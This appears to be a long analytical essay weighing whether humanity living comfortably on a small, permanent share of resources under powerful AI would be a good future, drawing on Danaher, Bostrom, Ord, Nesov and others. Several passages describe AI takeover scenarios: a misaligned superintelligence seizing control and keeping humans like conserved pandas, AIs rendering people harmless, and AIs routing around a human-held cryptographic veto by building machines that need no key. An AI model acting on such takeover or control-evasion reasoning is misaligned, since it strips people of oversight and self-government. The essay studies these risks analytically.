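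Hetschko and colleagues explain this by social norms. People of working age feel they ought to have a job, while pensioners don't. They add in a VoxEU summary, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, that retirement brought satisfaction back to its level before the last spell of unemployment. But women with no earlier long spell of unemployment gained almost nothing, while men in the same group gained about 0.4 points.

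Studies in Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa support the explanation. They found that unemployment lowers life satisfaction less where more people are unemployed. Knabe and colleagues found that over the course of a day, long-term unemployed people feel about as good as employed people, even though they are much less satisfied with their lives. A hedonist might conclude that these people are doing fine, while a desire theorist would say that they lack something they want.

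If most of the harm of unemployment comes from falling short of what others expect, universal retirement might remove it, because nobody could look down on a neighbor for not having a job. But today's pensioners can usually look back on years of work, and many look after grandchildren or volunteer where people need help. If everyone were retired, people might lose these ways of being useful.

The best evidence that work has value beyond pay comes from a trial among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who aren't legally allowed to work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 people to three groups. One group had a part-time job for eight weeks, walking around the camp and recording what neighbors were doing. Another received the same money without the job, and the third received only a small fee for answering surveys. The job raised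 well-being by 0.21 points on an index of depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures. The money alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for another week without pay.

These refugees had fled mass violence and spent about eight waking hours a day napping or sitting idle. A rich retired person would have far more to do, so a job would probably help them less. Hussam and colleagues found that workers felt more valuable to their families, but found little sign that company or service to the community explained the benefit. If AI systems supplied everything a family needed, even a job created to improve well-being might not have the same effect.

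Stevenson describes a historical case that resembles automation more closely. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and processed food removed much of the need for housewives' skills, while their husbands' incomes continued to support them. At first, standards of housework rose and absorbed the time saved, and in 1965 American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week. Many felt that this work no longer served much purpose, which Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name". Friedan proposed that women find other roles in education, public life, creative work and paid jobs. Women's participation in the labor force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. Women adapted largely by moving into paid work, which full automation would make much harder.

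### Losing the link between effort and results

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, an essay for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, economist Ioana Marinescu describes two ways that a world without work could make lives worse. Both come from philosopher John Danaher's 2019 book *Automation and Utopia*.

The severance problem is that AI could break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. A biologist might spend ten years on a disease and then learn that an AI could have cured it in an afternoon, or already had. The work might still be enjoyable, but it would no longer be the reason anyone recovered, so the biologist would lose much of the sense of achievement.

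The agency problem is that people could lose the chance to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues. Generosity is difficult if everyone already has everything, and courage has little use if machines deal with every danger. Being able to see the results of one's effort doesn't always solve this problem, since a hermit who builds a cabin can see the result but hasn't helped anybody.

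In her reply, Marinescu draws on *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Stevenson also uses the term, noting that it often refers to family, hobbies, faith or craft rather than a job. Marinescu's example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and enjoys music and photographing trees. She argues that his attitude, rather than his particular job, makes his life meaningful.

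The example is weaker than it looks because Hirayama's work is useful. If he stopped, the toilets would be dirty. If a robot cleaned each one perfectly a minute before he arrived, he could still go through the motions carefully, but his pride in serving others would rest on a mistake. A good attitude may make useful work satisfying but not be enough when the work is useless.

Other activities keep more of their value because it matters who does them. A child wants a parent to come to the school play, and a robot is no substitute. Friends want each other's company. For a believer, prayer is no less valuable if a machine could recite it more fluently. These activities largely avoid both problems, since the person's presence is part of what others value. A hand-knitted sweater is a mixed case because it keeps its value as a gift, but the knitter can no longer take pride in keeping someone warm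 who would otherwise have been cold.

Many people already find purpose outside paid work. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers felt a greater sense of purpose after they retired. A Japanese government survey found that people with more *ikigai* (sense of purpose) volunteer and take part in community life more often, though purpose may lead people to volunteer rather than the reverse.

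Free time doesn't guarantee any of this. Americans' average time with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic. AI companions could reduce that time further by being more patient and entertaining than friends. Marinescu warns that people now get up and do things to earn wages, and that they may have no comparable incentive to pursue what makes life worthwhile. She also notes that Danaher lists threats that don't depend on jobs, such as AI that captures people's attention or makes the world too complicated for them to understand.

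### Danaher's games

Danaher thinks work is bad for most people and doesn't want to save it. One alternative he considers is a "cyborg utopia", in which people merge with technology so that they can keep up with machines and still make a difference. He worries that this would prolong the competition and drudgery of working life, and that the technology may be a long way off. He prefers a "virtual utopia", which doesn't have to be computer-generated. In it, people give up trying to run the world and devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose stakes they largely invent.

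He builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but the point is to get it there with a club. A better machine therefore doesn't threaten the game, because nobody needed the ball in the hole. Chess supports this, since the website Chess.com had more than 100 million registered members by 2022, 25 years after a computer beat the world champion. Players can still develop skill, make friends and behave well or badly toward opponents.

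The philosopher Thomas Hurka holds that doing something difficult is good in itself, which supports Danaher's proposal because it would make success in games a real achievement. But Hurka also thinks it is better to do something difficult that has a valuable result. If so, curing a disease is a greater achievement than winning an equally difficult tournament, and a world of games offers only the lesser kind. Danaher's proposal therefore eases the severance problem but doesn't solve it.

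Suits also worried that people in his utopia might find life not worth living if they came to believe they were only playing games. People who play games today are weak evidence against this, since most have families and jobs that matter to them outside the game.

### Bostrom's solved world

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls a utopia "shallow" if people still have problems but handle them better. Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagining a "post-instrumental" world where no practical purpose requires human effort and people can reshape human nature itself. Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of the book that even exercise and study would be unnecessary there, because tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept and an AI could edit new skills into their brains.

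If AI only automates jobs, Bostrom recommends a culture that educates people for leisure, including art, sport, nature, conversation and spirituality. If people also lose their purpose, he suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might compensate. AI could also design absorbing challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose. The refugee trial gives this some support, because the job helped even though researchers had designed it. But an artificial purpose might not last if people could ask the AI to finish the task whenever it became hard. Some people can ignore an easier option, as mountaineers do when they climb peaks they could reach by helicopter. Others might need to arrange in advance for the AI to refuse to help.

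Bostrom also answers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who thinks a meaningful life must be directed toward the good in a way that produces value. People in a solved world might produce nothing that machines couldn't produce better. Bostrom asks why being a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good wouldn't be enough, and develops a theory of meaning that allows this.

Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor explains how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning. Without a way to compare them, we can't tell whether the pleasure is enough compensation. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* similarly complains that the book surveys possible answers instead of settling on one. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) finds the vision encouraging intellectually but lacking emotionally.

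Bostrom's reply to Metz seems strongest for people who couldn't help even if they tried. We don't think less of a bedridden person who loves others but can do little for them. Still, we would usually pity that person, which suggests that appreciating the good doesn't fully replace contributing to it. If an objective list of the goods in a life includes achievement, people in a solved world would have less of one important good, even if they had far more of the others.

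### Living beside richer and more capable machines

People who have plenty may still mind being poor and slow compared with AI systems. How much they mind probably depends on whether they see those systems as people like themselves. In 1954, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that we judge ourselves mainly against others similar to us. Later research largely supports this. For example, Andrew Clark and Claudia Senik found in survey data that European workers most often compared their incomes with those of colleagues.

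People can become less satisfied when they compare their income with that of neighbors or coworkers. Erzo Luttmer found that Americans were less happy when their neighbors earned more, by about as much as if their own income had fallen by a similar amount. The effect was stronger for people who socialized with their neighbors. In an experiment by David Card and colleagues, University of California employees learned about a website listing everyone's pay. Those who earned less than their peers became less satisfied with their jobs, while those who earned more became no happier.

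On this evidence, people might be bothered less by an AI that owned a star than by a cousin with a bigger house, just as few runners feel humiliated that cars are faster. People can also seek status in small groups. If 8 billion people each joined one club of 50, there would be 160 million clubs, each with its own best player.

Comparisons between humans may be the greater danger. *What Money Can't Buy* reports that Qatari citizens who think the state distributes benefits unfairly are less satisfied with those benefits, however well off they are themselves. An AI economy that made some shareholders thousands of times richer than their neighbors could cause similar resentment even if nobody was poor. Dividing the human share roughly equally might therefore make people more content than enlarging it would.

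AI systems may not remain as distant from us as cars, though. People who work, argue and fall in love with them could come to see them as peers, and friends who enhanced their own minds would be even harder to ignore. Nobody has spent a lifetime among companions who were better at everything. Children live happily among adults who surpass them in wealth and nearly every skill, but they expect to catch up as they grow up.

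## Judging whether a small, permanent share is a good future for humanity

Everyone alive could live well on a small share while humanity as a whole lost most of its potential. Many writers on AI would call that a disaster, though many other people would consider it a good outcome. They disagree about how much the rest of the universe matters, whether people can be free while they depend on someone else's goodwill, and whether AI systems' own lives count.

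### Existential catastrophe without deaths

Ord counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if it kills no one. Bostrom's definition also covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential, along with early extinction. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes Ord's comparison with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time, but the choice may still ruin the child's future. Ord adds that permanently locking in today's civilization would count as a catastrophe if humanity could have achieved far more.

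In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) give an example closer to humanity living on a small, permanent share. A misaligned superintelligence takes control, conserves humans as we conserve giant pandas, and does nothing worthwhile with everything else. They count this as an existential catastrophe. It fits less neatly into Ord's three types: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. A dystopia in his sense has "little or no value", which doesn't seem to describe a world full of contented people.

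How much potential a small share leaves humanity depends on how value rises with resources. The table compares shares for 8 billion people with all the starlight in the reachable universe. The middle column assumes that a person's benefit is zero at 100 watts and rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in power, as in the earlier comparison of humans with super-beneficiaries. The last column also assumes that power beyond 1 megawatt per person adds no benefit.

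| What humans keep | Value proportional to energy | Equal gain from each tenfold increase | No gain above 1 megawatt each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilowatts each | 2 × 10^-33 | 6% | 50% |
| 1 megawatt each | 2 × 10^-31 | 12% | 100% |
| The Sun's whole output | 1 × 10^-20 | 42% | 100% |
| 1% of all the starlight | 1% | 94% | 100% |

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* counts any future less than 10% as good as it could have been as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, using the values in the middle column, it would be a catastrophe if each person got a pension of 10 kilowatts, but not if humanity owned the Sun. Both are tiny shares of the universe, so people with moderate views should care a lot about which one humanity gets.

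Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses gambles to explain what such percentages mean. A future is worth 6% of the best one if having it for certain is as good as a 6% chance of the best future and a 94% chance of extinction soon. Someone who accepts the first column should therefore give up a secure solar system for one chance in a billion billion of getting everything, even though humanity would die out if the gamble failed.

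MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion free and happy people on a restored Earth and beyond. They report the intuition that we shouldn't trade this utopia for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good that future would be. But putting a ceiling on value causes problems too. If good has a ceiling and suffering doesn't, even a minuscule risk of misery on a cosmic scale could outweigh every good future, making extinction preferable. Still, the view that each extra galaxy adds as much value as the last seems harder to believe than the view that each adds less.

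A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean a bleak life. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our world, even without any of its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

### Why permanence matters

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. If humanity's "potential" means the best future that could happen, the dictatorship hasn't reduced it, because that future is still possible. Greaves thinks this is the wrong result and prefers to measure the loss of expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability.

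If value is proportional to energy, then for a humanity living on a small share, a 1% chance of one day regaining control is worth a billion billion times as much as owning the Sun. People who hold this view should therefore care much more about whether humans could renegotiate than about how generous the first settlement is.

### What Nesov thinks humanity would lose

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov expects humanity to survive on a small share of resources, an outcome he calls permanent disempowerment. People may live comfortably but can never regain control of most resources or decisions. He puts the probability of extinction at about 20%, of humanity getting a significant part of the universe at 2%, and of a future that warps people against their considered wishes at 1%. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment without such warping.

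Nesov expects life on a small, permanent share to be very good, because an AI that had decided to keep humanity would free up almost no resources by doing it badly. But people who wanted to become as capable as the leading AIs would eventually be unable to grow further, because a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, and a mind spread over several stars would have to wait years for signals to cross between them.

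A small share also limits how long people can live, since stars burn out and any store of energy runs down:

lifespan = energy stored / power used

This limit is very distant for people who want only ordinary comfort. If people could take the Sun apart and fuse its hydrogen slowly, 8 billion of them could use 10 kilowatts each for about 3 × 10^23 years, more than 10 trillion times the age of the universe. At a gigawatt each, the hydrogen would last about 3 × 10^18 years. But a right only to sunlight on Earth, and not to the Sun's matter, would be worth little after a few billion years. Nesov's complaint is therefore strongest for people who want much larger minds, or whose share is an income of energy rather than a store of it.

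One commenter calls Nesov's outcome very fragile, because an AI that valued people slightly less would let them die and one that valued them slightly more would share real power. This seems wrong if the low estimates of the resources needed to preserve Earth are right. An AI with no rivals and no hurry could preserve Earth with less than a billionth of its resources, while sharing power might mean giving up 1% or more. Its concern for humans could therefore vary by a factor of 10 million and still leave them a small, comfortable share.

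Another commenter asks why intelligent minds would want everything, when many human traditions praise moderation. Competition is one reason they might, but it doesn't always favor the greediest. The heads of trillion-dollar companies are usually less ruthless than warlords, perhaps because states and laws restrain them. If AIs built similar institutions, humans might get a larger share than Nesov expects.

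### Whether humanity should wait

Nesov thinks most arguments about the speed of AI development use the wrong timescale. Even if AIs would give humanity its small share within ten years, people could wait as long as 1,000 years while they learned to build superintelligence that shared their values. At Ord's rate, humanity would lose access to about 2 parts in 10 million of the reachable universe over that time. The wait would be worth it if it raised Nesov's 2% chance of a great future by just 4 parts in a billion, provided value is proportional to resources and nothing else went wrong in the meantime.

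Something else might well go wrong while humanity waits. Nesov replies that people cause nearly all the serious risks on that timescale, and that a world able to stop everyone from building superintelligence could probably prevent engineered plagues too. Even if civilization had a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Waiting would still be the better choice if survivors then had more than about a 5% chance of a great future.

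However, stopping AI development everywhere for centuries would probably require a very powerful government. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes every later century 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian rule. This lowers the expected value of the future, since a 99% chance of the full value is better than a guaranteed 95% of it. A thousand-year ban on AI development could also entrench authoritarian rule, though its potential benefit is much larger.

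Waiting would also deprive most people now alive of any chance to see the benefits. Nesov suspects that few people who raise this objection take it seriously, because hardly any of them have arranged to have their brains frozen in the hope of later revival. One commenter said he hadn't because he doubted that a reconstructed brain would be him and that anyone would maintain the storage tanks through years of upheaval. Nesov answered that the tanks lose only about 1% of their liquid nitrogen a day, so staff need to refill them only every few days or weeks.

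That answers the practical doubt at most. People can badly want to live longer and still not expect cryonics to work, so its unpopularity is poor evidence that they are insincere. Given Nesov's odds, someone who cares only about people alive today might prefer a nearly 80% chance that humanity survives comfortably to a pause that none of them would outlive. Even that person should hesitate, because Nesov allows that AIs might let everyone die and recreate humanity later. A pause of ten or twenty years might also suit both sides far better than one of 1,000 years.

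### What people care about

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Carl Shulman argued that most people care far more about whether they and their loved ones will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thought that if AIs would probably let people live on a small share, telling people that they will almost certainly die would mislead them about what matters most to them. He compared this to climate activists claiming that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

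Nate Soares accepted that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system, though he thought that outcome unlikely. But he disputed Shulman's claim about values. He wrote that many people say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their families, but guessed that on reflection they would realize they were mistaken. Soares mostly wants to make the future of the universe wonderful, and thinks it matters little by comparison whether some people survive in an alien zoo.

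There is little direct survey evidence on this. MacAskill and Assadi report that, in informal polls, people generally wouldn't accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They acknowledge that a simple desire not to die could explain this.

In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80%. When the question specified that survivors would go on to a very long and much better future, about three-quarters thought so. This fits Shulman's view of people's first reactions and suggests that Soares is right that reflection can change them. But as far as anyone knows, a long and happy future on Earth would satisfy most of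 those respondents, so the study is little evidence of how much people would value having galaxies too.

A model that MacAskill and Assadi discuss could reconcile the two positions. It divides a person's satisfaction into two parts:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what people spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. The benefit f(x) levels off as x grows, while g(y) keeps rising in proportion to y. Suppose a comfortable life is worth 1 unit to someone, and each trillion stars put to good use is also worth 1 unit. Nobody would notice a concern this weak in everyday life, but putting 10^22 stars to good use would be worth 10 billion units to that person.

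But this person should also give up a comfortable life for a one-in-a-billion chance of securing all those stars for humanity. Hardly anyone would, which suggests that g levels off for most people too. Shulman seems right about what most people want now, and Soares's prediction about what they would want on reflection remains a guess. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that researchers who define existential risk by lost potential rely on values that most people don't share. That is a good reason to report the chances of death and of losing control separately, since people may differ greatly in how much they care about each.

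### Freedom and dependence

Someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies may still object to living at an AI's discretion. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican theory of freedom, holds that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. Isaiah Berlin held instead that people are unfree only to the extent that someone actually interferes.

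Pettit's example is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but Pettit thinks she isn't free, however kind her husband is, because she can do as she likes only while he lets her. Pettit also argues that if freedom were only the absence of interference, prisoners could make themselves freer by charming their jailers. People whose comfort depended on an AI's goodwill would have a similar reason to flatter it and keep their complaints to themselves. They would be worse off than Nora in one respect, because she leaves her husband at the end of the play and they could not leave the AI.

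Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit, reply that a power nobody is likely to use hardly reduces anyone's freedom. An AI with stable, kind values might interfere less than any human government. This objection is serious, but it is weaker when the arrangement is permanent. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of turning against people each year would have a 63% chance of doing so within a million years. The risk stays low only if the AI's values are fixed, and people would have no way to check this.

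Enforceable rights would help if people had some control over the enforcement. If AI judges and AI police could together cancel a right, people would have it only as long as those AIs chose to honor it. The AIs would need to be divided, so that some would defend a human claim against the others, and people would need a say in choosing the judges. Similar arrangements protect citizens who depend on a state from abuse of its power.

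A veto is similar. If the AIs could ignore it, it would work only when they chose to honor it. It would give people real power if the AIs needed human consent for something they couldn't get any other way, such as the use of a cryptographic key that only a human assembly controlled. But that power would last only while the AIs used machines that required the key, and they could build new ones that didn't.

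A territory would free people from relying on payments, but they would still need some way to defend it. Nesov's version of a comfortable future offers less than a territory, because he expects the AIs to make humanity harmless, perhaps by giving people no direct access to the physical world. People living inside a computer might have a whole planet of their own, but whoever ran the computer could switch it off.

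Nesov argues that a managed world needn't be coercive, since we live entirely within the laws of physics and don't feel that they override our will. Pettit could answer that an AI, unlike the laws of physics, could choose to change how it treats people. An AI that had irreversibly given up its power over people would be more like physics, and they would be freer. However, if nobody can change the terms, people can't improve them either, so the safest guarantee against an AI's whims could also make a small share permanent.

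Dependence lowers the value of an otherwise good future more if the factors that make it good are multiplied than if they are averaged. In one of Forethought's models, the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. Suppose comfort, health, friendship and variety all score 1, but self-government scores only 0.1. The average is 0.82 and the product is 0.1. Someone who thinks self-government affects the worth of everything else will use the product, and might regard a comfortable but dependent future as mostly a failure.

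### AI successors and the rest of the universe

So far the comparison has treated whatever AIs do with the rest of the universe as worthless. If AIs have valuable lives, the human share is only a small part of the picture. The value of the whole future is

V = h × v(human) + (1 − h) × v(AI)

where h is the human share of resources and v is the value that each side gets from a unit of them. If humans keep only the Sun, h is about 10^-20. Even if AIs get only 1% as much value from each unit, they will produce nearly all the value there is.

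The standard definitions of existential catastrophe allow that a future dominated by AIs could be good. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord as saying that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we create. Greaves adds that replacement by AIs need not be a catastrophe if they are intelligent and sentient. Even unconscious AIs might create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* counts disempowerment by a superintelligence as a failure to survive, but specifies that the superintelligence is "valueless".

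Nobody knows whether powerful AIs would be conscious. Asking them wouldn't settle the question, because a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. The size of the human share may hint at what the AIs care about, but a small share could belong to a wonderful future or an almost empty one. If an AI gave people little because other minds would gain more from the same resources, it would probably fill the universe with good lives. An AI that spared people because a billionth of its concern was for others would have no particular reason to create those lives.

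Humans also have no clear claim to most of the universe. They haven't settled it, improved it or even seen most of it. Nesov points out that humanity is the only known claimant at present, but this shows only that people could get it, not that they deserve it. Forethought finds problems with every obvious rule for dividing it. Giving resources to whoever arrives first rewards those most willing to grab them, and giving everyone alive an equal share leaves much of the universe with people who may waste it or use it to do harm. On some environmentalist views, most of the universe should remain a nature preserve, so neither humans nor AIs should take it.

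These points weaken the complaint that humans would have lost their property. But an AI would still wrong people if it took Earth from those who already live there, or shut them out of decisions about their own lives. Humans could also wrong AIs. Forethought considers one future in which people own digital minds like any other software, and another in which digital minds get the vote and soon outnumber everyone else. People who believe all minds count equally will worry more about the first, while those who think human values are especially important will worry more about the second.

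### Ranking the outcomes

The table compares five outcomes, assuming AIs continue to exist in all of them. In *comfort at discretion*, AIs support people only because they choose to. In *comfort by right*, people have a small share and can enforce their claim to it. In *shared control*, humans and AIs divide both resources and decisions, and neither can overrule the other. In *human control*, people decide what happens to most of the universe.

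| Outcome | Survival and comfort matter most | Freedom from domination matters most | Humanity's use of the universe matters most | All minds count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Worst | Worst | Worst, by a tiny margin | Bad for people, but the total depends on the AIs' lives |
| Comfort at discretion | Fourth, because it is insecure | Fourth | Fourth, barely better than extinction | Slightly better than extinction with the same AIs |
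| Comfort by right | Joint best | Third | Third, and much better than fourth if people can renegotiate | About the same as comfort at discretion |
| Shared control | Joint best | Joint best | Second | Probably best, since both sides can protect themselves |
| Human control | Joint best | Joint best if many people hold the power | Best | Good only if people treat digital minds well |

On the first three views, extinction is the worst outcome and shared control is better than comfort at an AI's discretion, so the views differ mainly over which risks are worth taking. Suppose people could either accept 10 kilowatts each at an AI's discretion or gamble on gaining human control and go extinct if they failed. Someone who wants only survival and comfort would need to be almost certain of winning before taking the gamble. If each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable, a chance of winning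 above 6% justifies it, and if value is proportional to resources, almost any chance does.
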